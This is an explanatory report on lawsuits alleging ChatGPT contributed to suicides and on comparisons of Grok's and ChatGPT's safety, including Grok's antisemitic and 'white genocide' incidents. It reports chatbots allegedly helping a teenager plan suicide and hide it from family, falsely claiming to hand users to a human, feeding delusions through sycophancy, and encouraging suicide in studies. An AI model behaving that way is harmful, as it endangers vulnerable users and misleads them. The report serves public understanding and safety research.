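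Musk's credibility mattered because much of his case came down to what he had understood when he gave his money and when he realised that OpenAI had changed, and jurors had to rely on his word for most of that. In her order of 25 March 2026 for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and wrote that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". She would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI, but Savitt did not need one because the letter gave him a short, clear example of Musk speaking publicly for safety without mentioning that he had a company of his own.

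The year also mattered. Musk had told the court that in 2023 he concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to look into it. A juror who knew that he founded a competitor that same year might wonder whether his conclusion about OpenAI led him to start the company, or the reverse.

However, rivalry with OpenAI cannot explain what Musk wrote around its founding in 2015. He had no competing AI laboratory when he answered "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for a foundation that would put safety first.

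## Has ChatGPT been shown to cause suicides?

By early December 2026, no court had found that ChatGPT caused a suicide or any other death. Bereaved families have made detailed claims that it did, and OpenAI has admitted some of the weaknesses they describe, but the families are still waiting for a verdict. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that they were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

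### From one lawsuit to many

When Musk testified in September 2025, he had little evidence that ChatGPT had led to suicides. The main case he could have known about was a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine had filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August over the death in April of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI had offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the complaint, but it had not yet responded to the allegations.

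By the time the transcript came out in late February 2026, there were many more suits. On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve of them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Some of the plaintiffs were suing over psychological harm to themselves. But the lawyers who asked for the grouping counted five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those claims were over the suicides of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The estate of a sixth person, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had sued in federal court in December 2025.

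By December 2026, families or estates had sued over at least eight suicides. The later suits were over the deaths of Alice Carrier, whose mother sued in June, and 15-year-old Mathias Habib, whose case followed in October. There were also suits over at least two other deaths, those of Soelberg's mother, whom he killed, and a woman with epilepsy. The woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

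These are minimum figures, and there seems to be no official count. A count of lawsuits would only show how many families sued, so the number of deaths in which ChatGPT played a part could be much higher or much lower.

### What the Raines allege

According to the Raines' original complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it that he was lonely and felt nothing after his grandmother and dog died. In December he brought up suicide. His parents allege that from January 2025 the chatbot gave him information about methods, and that in the days before he died on 11 April it helped him plan his death, offered to help him write a note and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They say it sometimes mentioned crisis services but never ended a conversation.

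The family's lawyers expanded the case that autumn in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. By March he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had stored his age, 16. Yet OpenAI's systems did not cut off the conversations or alert his parents.

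The count of 1,275 does not separate harmful replies from any that gave Adam the name of a suicide hotline. The lawyers write that OpenAI tracked the crisis "in real-time", but they don't explain how the family got the scores. They may have run his saved chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the scores show what the tool could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI saw.

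The tool rated the last photograph Adam sent as carrying no risk of self-harm, although his parents consider it an unmistakable warning. This rating supports the argument that OpenAI's safeguards did not work, but makes it harder to argue that the company's systems recognised the emergency that night.

The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of weakening its rules on purpose. From 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. This required the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but prohibited it from trying to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on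 risky situations, but still forbade the model to encourage or enable it.

The lawyers call this the end of a ban on any discussion of suicide. That looks like an overstatement, since the old wording covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and someone who says he feels hopeless isn't asking for that. Their other criticism is harder to answer. If a model is never allowed to leave the conversation, a user who wants dangerous help can keep trying indefinitely, and the safeguards have to work every time.

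The Raines make seven claims, most of them under product liability law. The first is that GPT-4o's design was defective. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines say GPT-4o fails both of California's tests for defective design because it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect and its dangers outweighed its benefits. They also say OpenAI failed to warn users and parents that people could become dependent on the chatbot and that its safeguards had limits.

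They then repeat the same two complaints as negligence claims, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The remaining claims are unfair business practices, wrongful death and a "survival action", in which relatives pursue the claim the dead person could have brought. The family wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's lawyers also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, including from "crisis resources and trusted individuals"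 (Carrier Management, 2025).

The lawyers said Adam had tried to get around the safeguards and had broken the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes them blaming his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. They also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", as quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of a news report.

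OpenAI's best argument is that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT. Even his family's complaint quotes him telling the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT therefore did not give him the idea, but it could still have contributed to his acting on it when he did.

The hundred referrals are also some evidence in ChatGPT's favor, but they don't contradict the parents, who say the warnings came alongside harmful replies. Adam had thousands of chats with ChatGPT, and if it referred him to a hotline at one point and helped him plan his suicide at another, its safeguards failed.

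The argument from the terms of use is much weaker. OpenAI wrote rules for those conversations, so it must have known that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some users talked about suicide, and it can hardly call such use unforeseeable. Blaming the people around Adam is also risky, because a jury may hear that ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

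The Raines opposed grouping their case with the others, while OpenAI supported it. The judge approved the grouping and paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge could take over. *Raine* is now part of that larger proceeding, and lawyers were still preparing to add cases to it in October 2026.

### How a chatbot might make a suicidal person worse

The plaintiffs in the twelve grouped cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their lawyers describe a process that combines several ordinary features of the product.

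A chatbot could contribute to a suicide by agreeing too readily with the user, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If someone believes that his life is hopeless, a reply that treats the belief as reasonable may strengthen it.

Memory makes the agreement more personal. By default, GPT-4o saved details that users shared and used them in later chats, so its replies could reflect things they had confided over months. In principle this could protect people, because a record of earlier suicidal remarks is an added reason to treat the next one as an emergency. The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI gave up that protection by telling the model to "assume best intentions".

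The safeguards also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A language model's safety training is only one influence on its replies, and the conversation so far is another. In a short exchange, the training usually has the stronger effect. After hundreds of messages, the mood and direction of the conversation probably matter more, and a model that gave a hotline number at the first mention of suicide may later go along with the user.

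Finally, the user comes to depend on the chatbot. It answers at any hour, however often he writes, so he confides in it more and in other people less. That leaves fewer people who might notice how ill he is. His conversations with the chatbot also get longer, and its safeguards are weakest in long conversations.

Dependence is the hardest part of this account to test. The Raines' lawyers say Adam went from less than an hour a day on ChatGPT in December to nearly four in March. But someone whose depression was getting worse for other reasons might also have spent more time on it, so the increase does not show whether the dependence or the worsening depression came first.

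The research the plaintiffs' lawyers cited in late 2025 doesn't settle the matter either. The lawyers say that humanlike mannerisms foreseeably harm vulnerable users, but the study their memorandum cites for this is a pilot project that used chatbots to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients. The other studies it cites on the psychological risks came out before GPT-4o existed, so they may support a general worry about chatbots but can't show how GPT-4o affected its users. A decisive experiment would be unethical because it would have to expose suicidal people to harmful replies and count how many died.

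### What OpenAI has conceded and changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded one part of their case in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that first points to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. This is the best evidence for any part of the alleged process, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

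OpenAI's own test results are consistent with this. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, also gave results for GPT-4o. Edelson PC noticed that GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but scored only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that relied on single-question tests would have thought its model much safer than it was.

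The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI was describing an update that it released and withdrew in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows that a version of GPT-4o could become badly sycophantic, but not that the version Adam used was as sycophantic.

After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and set up an eight-member council on well-being. Altman wrote on 14 October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He added that OpenAI had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases.

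The Raines' lawyers call these changes cosmetic. Parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and a *Washington Post* reporter got past them within minutes. The lawyers' main objection is that OpenAI did not bring back the old refusal rule. But a flat refusal may not be what a suicidal person needs. In September 2025, a group of clinicians wrote to OpenAI asking that ChatGPT instead respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it is not human and directing the user to people who can help.

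None of this is an admission that ChatGPT caused a death. A company can fix a real defect that played no part in a particular case. California courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use later improvements to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but they do allow it in strict liability cases.

### Later cases

The same few law firms wrote many of the suits that followed *Raine*, so the similarities between the suits add less support for the claim than they might seem to. The memorandum filed to group the cases lists ChatGPT's design faults in almost the same words as the *Raine* complaint, and Tech Justice Law Project worked on both. The cases are more informative where their facts differ.

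Zane Shamblin was 23, so his case does not raise questions about children or parental controls. His parents allege that GPT-4o caused his mental illness and his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They also say the chatbot told him it was handing the conversation over to a human when it was not. If so, he may have believed that help was coming. It should be easier to establish whether this happened than whether he had become dependent on the chatbot.

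Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. This seems to be the case Musk called "diabolical" on X. The lawyers say ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The chatbot allegedly worsened a delusion that ended in his suicide. Adams's estate sued in state court over her killing, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his death, so the two courts could reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

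Alice Carrier's mother, who is Canadian, sued OpenAI in California on 11 June 2026, making the same seven claims as the Raines. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the case as part of a growing series. Carrier had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, but judging whether ChatGPT made things worse would require evidence about its replies and the months before.

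Mathias Habib's case differs most from Adam Raine's. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes him as a healthy boy from Lebanon with no history of mental illness. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations he hadn't asked for, which convinced him that life was suffering. They also say the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

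OpenAI has defended *Raine* by pointing to Adam's years of earlier suicidal thoughts, but it could not easily use that defense in Mathias's case. Mathias's case also fits the alleged process less well. His father says he had only "a few conversations" with ChatGPT over three months, which doesn't sound like the dependence Adam developed over thousands of messages. Teenagers also hide distress, so nobody knowing of a problem is weak evidence that there was none.

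Some plaintiffs are suing over harm they survived. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Two of the plaintiffs who sued alongside the Habibs in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say they are recovering from psychosis that the chatbot brought on. These cases may be better tests of whether ChatGPT harms users in the way alleged than the suits over deaths, because survivors can testify about what they believed, what else was going on in their lives and why they kept returning to the chatbot.

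### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot has encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

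The nine state lawsuits support the families' claims less than nine independent investigations would, because the eight filed in October share lawyers and long identical passages and are closer to one investigation than eight. A state that sues over misleading safety claims also generally has to show that the company misled consumers, which it can often do without proving that the product killed anyone, so OpenAI could lose all nine cases without any court deciding why Adam Raine died.

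### What proof of causation requires

To win damages for Adam's death, the Raines have to show that ChatGPT's design more likely than not helped cause it. They say the design was a "substantial factor", which is the usual test for causation in California. A substantial factor contributes to the harm in more than a trivial or remote way. It need not be the only or main cause, but it generally does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

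This test is easier to meet than Musk's phrase "because of ChatGPT" might suggest. A jury could accept everything OpenAI says about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and still find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, if jurors thought he would otherwise have lived. The jury could also divide the blame and reduce the damages.

It is very hard to judge whether a suicide would have happened without ChatGPT. Suicide usually has several causes, such as mental illness, a loss, isolation and a bad night, and any of them may have been necessary but not sufficient. The person who could best explain the decision is dead. Nobody knows whether Adam would have turned to his brother, a worse website or no one if ChatGPT had not been there.

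American courts also used to treat suicide as a free act that broke the link between an earlier wrong and the death. They now allow exceptions, for example where the defendant's conduct brought on the person's mental state at the time of the suicide. This may be one reason the Shamblins say that ChatGPT caused their son's illness as well as his suicide.

On the other hand, these families have better evidence than most. Relatives usually have to reconstruct the last months before a suicide from memory, but these families have thousands of dated messages. A psychiatrist can use them to follow how the person's thinking changed from day to day and how the chatbot answered each time. The logs still have a large gap, since they omit whatever the user chose not to type. But if a plan became more definite right after particular replies, that would be strong evidence that the replies mattered.

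A verdict for one family would mean only that ChatGPT probably contributed to that death, not that it raises the number of suicides overall.

The courts have so far ruled only on preliminary matters. The most useful ruling for the families came in a case against another company, Character.AI, which a mother sued in Florida after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and refused to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, Bloomberg Law reported. The judge also accepted that a chatbot may count as a product, according to George Mason University (2026). This matters because strict liability applies to products, not ideas. But the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true and decide only whether they would justify a claim, and the ruling does not bind courts in California.

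In the federal suit over Soelberg's death, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss the case because of the similar one in state court. He refused on 13 April 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve all the issues. His five-page ruling was about whether two courts could hear related cases at the same time, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to Soelberg's death. The headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* might wrongly suggest that he had found some merit in the claims.

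## Does the absence of known Grok suicides show that Grok is safer?

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that Grok is safer, and the most direct tests of the two chatbots suggest that Grok is less safe. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued xAI claiming that Grok talked someone into suicide, while families had sued OpenAI over at least eight suicides. But ChatGPT has had far more users for most of its existence, so Grok could be just as dangerous and still have no known cases because fewer people used it.

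### Are there really no cases?

The law firm Morgan & Morgan has every reason to find a case against Grok, but its *Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), a web page meant to attract clients, stated in August that there did not appear to be any "widely reported" lawsuit claiming that Grok had caused a child's suicide. That statement doesn't cover adults, but other searches also found no Grok suicide cases. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, found at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm linked to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. In July, a lawyer who represents many such families described her cases in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), and they involved ChatGPT, Character.AI and some smaller platforms. The two state attorneys general who sued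 Musk's companies in November did so over sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

One lawsuit against X and xAI mentions a suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the girls who are suing amended their complaint in July 2026 to add the case of a man who killed himself that March, after police discovered that he had used Grok to make sexual images of his stepdaughter. Without Grok there might have been no images and no investigation, but xAI's child-safety system also contributed to the investigation by reporting one of his requests, which brought in the police. For a comparison with the ChatGPT suits, a death should count as caused by a chatbot only if the chatbot's replies made the person more likely to attempt suicide. This death does not meet that definition. The complaint concerns the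 images, and the summary mentions no claim that Grok urged him to die. He also died six months after Musk testified.

Reports of delusions among Grok users are closer to what families say about ChatGPT. The Observer reported on Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, who began using Grok to find ways to earn money from home. He was soon talking to it for hours at a time about God and quantum mechanics, and it agreed with everything he said. He stopped sleeping and came to believe it was alive. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act in April 2025, and they now think his long conversations with Grok brought on a psychotic episode. He had earlier been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but had never been psychotic.

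Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, had a similar experience that August with Ani, an animated Grok character that users can talk to. PC Gamer, summarising a BBC investigation, wrote that he lived alone, had just lost his cat and was soon spending up to five hours a day with Ani. According to Futurism, the character told him that xAI had hired a company to watch him and that its people were coming to kill him. He sat at his kitchen table at 3 a.m. with a knife and a hammer, waiting for them. According to Hiru News, the voice told him, "They're going to make it look like suicide."

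Both men survived, so neither case contradicts what Musk said. But both episodes happened before he testified, and the press reported them only in 2026. For months, Jim's doctors didn't connect his illness with Grok. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. If he had died that spring, probably nobody would have recorded Grok as a cause.

### How many cases should there have been?

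Comparing the harm two products do requires dividing each product's number of cases by its exposure, meaning how many people use it, how much and for what. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Nolo, a legal publisher, cites a figure of 700 million from the same year.

That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are rough. A member of OpenAI's council on well-being told The Observer that the council did not know how the company had arrived at the estimate for psychosis or mania.

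Grok's exposure is harder to estimate. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok had reached 17.8 per cent of the American chatbot market in January 2026. Even if ChatGPT had all the rest of the market, Grok's share would have been about 22 per cent of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had only half the market, Grok's share would have been about 36 per cent of ChatGPT's. However, Reuters presented Grok's 17.8 per cent as a recent jump, so its share had been smaller in 2025.

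Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT had 10 alleged cases and Grok had one twentieth of ChatGPT's exposure. If the two were equally dangerous, the expected number of Grok cases would be 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number and e is about 2.718. Here the chance is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent, so Grok would most likely have no cases even though it was no safer than ChatGPT.

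Finding no cases would also be unsurprising if Grok were more dangerous than ChatGPT. If it were twice as dangerous, the expected number of cases would be 1, and the chance of seeing none would be 37 per cent. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only if Grok were about six times as dangerous.

The table repeats the calculation with the number of suicides that families had sued OpenAI over at each date, assuming equal risk throughout.

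| Assumptions | Expected Grok cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 10 ChatGPT cases, Grok at 5% of its exposure | 0.5 | 61% |
| September 2025: 1 case, Grok at 22% | 0.2 | 81% |
| December 2026: 8 cases, Grok at 5% | 0.4 | 67% |
| December 2026: 8 cases, Grok at 22% | 1.7 | 18% |
| December 2026: 8 cases, Grok at 36% | 2.8 | 6% |

When Musk testified, the lack of Grok cases was almost no evidence that Grok was safer. It is slightly stronger evidence now. If Grok's exposure had been at its January 2026 level all along, finding no cases by December would be mildly surprising and would count in Grok's favour. But at least six of the eight people died before 2026, when Grok had a smaller share, and a family may take months to sue. The formula also treats the cases as independent, but the same few law firms brought many of the suits against OpenAI, and seven families sued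 in a single month. When cases arrive in batches, a product is more likely to have none than the formula implies.

### Suicides that would have happened anyway

Roughly 9 people per 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. ChatGPT's users don't represent the world population, so the true number could be well above or below this, but it would still be far larger than eight.

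This background makes it impossible to judge either chatbot by counting users who died. If ChatGPT raised the number of suicides among its users by one per cent, about 700 more people would die each year, and their deaths would be very hard to detect among so many others. It would be just as hard to detect 700 people whom the chatbot had talked into getting help.

The same arithmetic applies to Grok. If it had a twentieth of ChatGPT's users, or 40 million people, about 3,600 of them would die by suicide in an ordinary year. If they confided in Grok as often as people confide in ChatGPT, about 60,000 a week would show signs of suicidal planning. Some of Grok's users have almost certainly killed themselves, and some probably talked to it about suicide first. Musk's statement is true only if Grok's replies contributed to none of those deaths.

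### Who uses Grok, and who would find out

Market share is a crude measure of exposure because it counts all use equally. Someone who asks a chatbot for a football score does not face the risk the families describe. Grok gained users in early 2026 during the scandal over its sexualised images, and people who joined to make pictures may not have gone on to talk to it about their lives.

On the other hand, xAI built its companion characters for intimate conversation, and released them in July 2025, two months before the deposition. The Conversation (2025) described how the companion Ani scores her exchanges with each user through an "Affection System", which draws the user in further and can unlock sexual content. According to Public Citizen, xAI released the companions to paying subscribers, which would have limited the number of users. Grok's app became the most popular in Japan within two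 days of the launch, but a suicide there would be unlikely to appear in a count of American lawsuits.

Users' ages also affect whether a death is linked publicly to a chatbot. Adam Raine came to ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, and parents are more likely to search a child's phone, and to sue, than the relatives of a middle-aged man who lived alone. If fewer teenagers use Grok, it would attract fewer lawsuits even if its replies were equally harmful. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, almost a year before Grok.

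Publicity also affects which cases become known. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an account of early reports of delusions, nearly all the cases involved ChatGPT, "the most widely used chatbot". Once newspapers have covered a few such cases, other families know what to look for and which lawyers to call. Jim understood what had happened to him only after he came across a news story about The Human Line, a support group that has collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving various chatbots. Researchers also focus on popular products. *AI and Suicide Prevention (2026)* describes a RAND Corporation comparison of how three leading chatbots, not including Grok, answered questions about suicide.

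Musk is so closely watched that a suicide a family blamed on his chatbot would be a major story. The press is therefore less likely to have missed a case that a family knows about.

The family would have to know that the person had talked to Grok, though. The suits against OpenAI rely on long written records that relatives found after a death. Morgan & Morgan advise parents to preserve Grok chats, X account records and devices before they disappear. Hourican's conversations were partly spoken, and relatives who did not know he talked to Ani might never have looked for a record.

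### The same messages to both chatbots

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by sending the same messages to both products and comparing the replies. Liao and colleagues, who work at Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, did this between May and July 2026 with the public versions of several chatbots. They had an AI model play six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, with one version of each person thinking about suicide and another planning it. Each chatbot had 120 conversations with them and gave 20 replies in each conversation. Another model checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming hopeless beliefs, glorifying death or drawing the user away from other people.

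Grok 4.3 showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5 per cent of its conversations, against 16.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It averaged 12 instances per conversation, about the same as the companion app Replika, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1. When the invented person moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of conversations with five or more instances rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok and fell from 23.3 to 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations but still went on to give harmful replies.

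The study's main weakness is that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, marked the replies and may have given higher marks to those that resembled its own. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the model's marks. Such a bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The invented people also spoke like Singaporeans, sometimes in Singlish, which may have affected some chatbots more than others.

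*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models on 589 excerpts from the real chatbot conversations of eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply, and GPT-5.1 scored it. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing the user's false beliefs, in 70 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the model in most of the suits against OpenAI, and 15.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4. Grok also had the highest rate of replies that facilitated harm, at 11.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

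Moore and colleagues advise against comparing different companies' models because the models came out at different times. The excerpts came mostly from GPT-4o conversations selected because they had gone badly, so they show how a model continues a harmful conversation but not how often it starts one. Most of the tests used no more than 20 messages, but when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41.1 per cent. Short tests may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for people who talk to them for months.

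A smaller study from the City University of New York and King's College London, released in April 2026, reached a similar ranking. It tested Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to 404 Media. The researchers invented one increasingly delusional user and coded 200 replies by hand, which avoided any bias from an AI judge. Luke Nicholls, who ran the tests, told The Observer that Grok was "almost completely unrestrained". When the user brought up suicide, Grok described death as a kind of liberation and encouraged him to act, and it responded similarly in four out of five repeats. GPT-4o was also dangerous, though less so, while GPT-5.2 was consistently safe. Because the study used only one invented user, it can't show how often Grok would behave like this with other people.

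All three studies found that Grok's 2026 replies were worse than those of OpenAI's newer models, and two found them worse even than GPT-4o's. But the studies used simulated users, so they couldn't measure suicides, and no one has measured how many harmful replies it takes to change what a real person does. The Grok versions tested also came out after September 2025, so the results don't show that Musk was wrong when he testified.

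*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health (2025)*, from the month of the deposition, found less difference between Grok and ChatGPT. It scored chatbots from 0 to 1 on five safety behaviours, including whether they told the user plainly that the situation was dangerous. Claude averaged 0.88 and Gemini 0.67, while Grok 3 and ChatGPT both scored below 0.5. Grok did better than ChatGPT on one of the five, since only Grok and Claude regularly invited the user to keep talking. That might help a lonely person through a bad night, but Jim and Hourican became ill during long conversations that Grok never tried to end.

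## What harms has Grok been blamed for?

Most complaints about Grok concern hateful posts and, above all, nonconsensual sexual images of real people, rather than suicide. Before Musk's deposition in September 2025, xAI had already apologised for antisemitic posts and released a flirtatious companion character that children could access. The image scandal, which did far more damage, started about three months after he testified.

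These harms are easier to trace than the deaths in the suits against OpenAI. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a jury may struggle to decide whether it did. xAI has admitted the antisemitic posts, and the images appeared publicly on Grok's own account. The dispute is mainly over whether the company or the users who requested the images should be held responsible for them.

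### "White genocide" and "MechaHitler"

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to X users began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of the question. Newsday (2025) reported that this happened in exchanges that had started with a streaming service, video games or baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?" The reply was about attacks on white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused some of its politicians of promoting such a genocide. The South African government strongly denies that there is one.

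Nearly two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot is given before a user types anything. An employee had changed it at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, against company policy, so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also said it would set up a team to monitor around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. xAI didn't say what had happened to the employee.

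The explanation is believable. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, as they would if someone had inserted an instruction. But it isn't reassuring that one person could bypass the company's review process in the middle of the night and change Grok's replies across X. xAI had given a similar explanation after Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking. Both changes suited Musk, which is suspicious but doesn't show that he ordered either one.

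The July incident was worse. On July 8, a few days after Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some users had done nothing to provoke these replies. xAI shut off Grok's replies that evening and published an explanation late that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

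xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought outdated instructions back into use. Its engineers ran experiments, including taking instructions out to see what changed, and identified three that had done the damage. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they made Grok match whatever it found in a thread, so that hateful posts drew hateful replies. xAI apologised "deeply", removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt.

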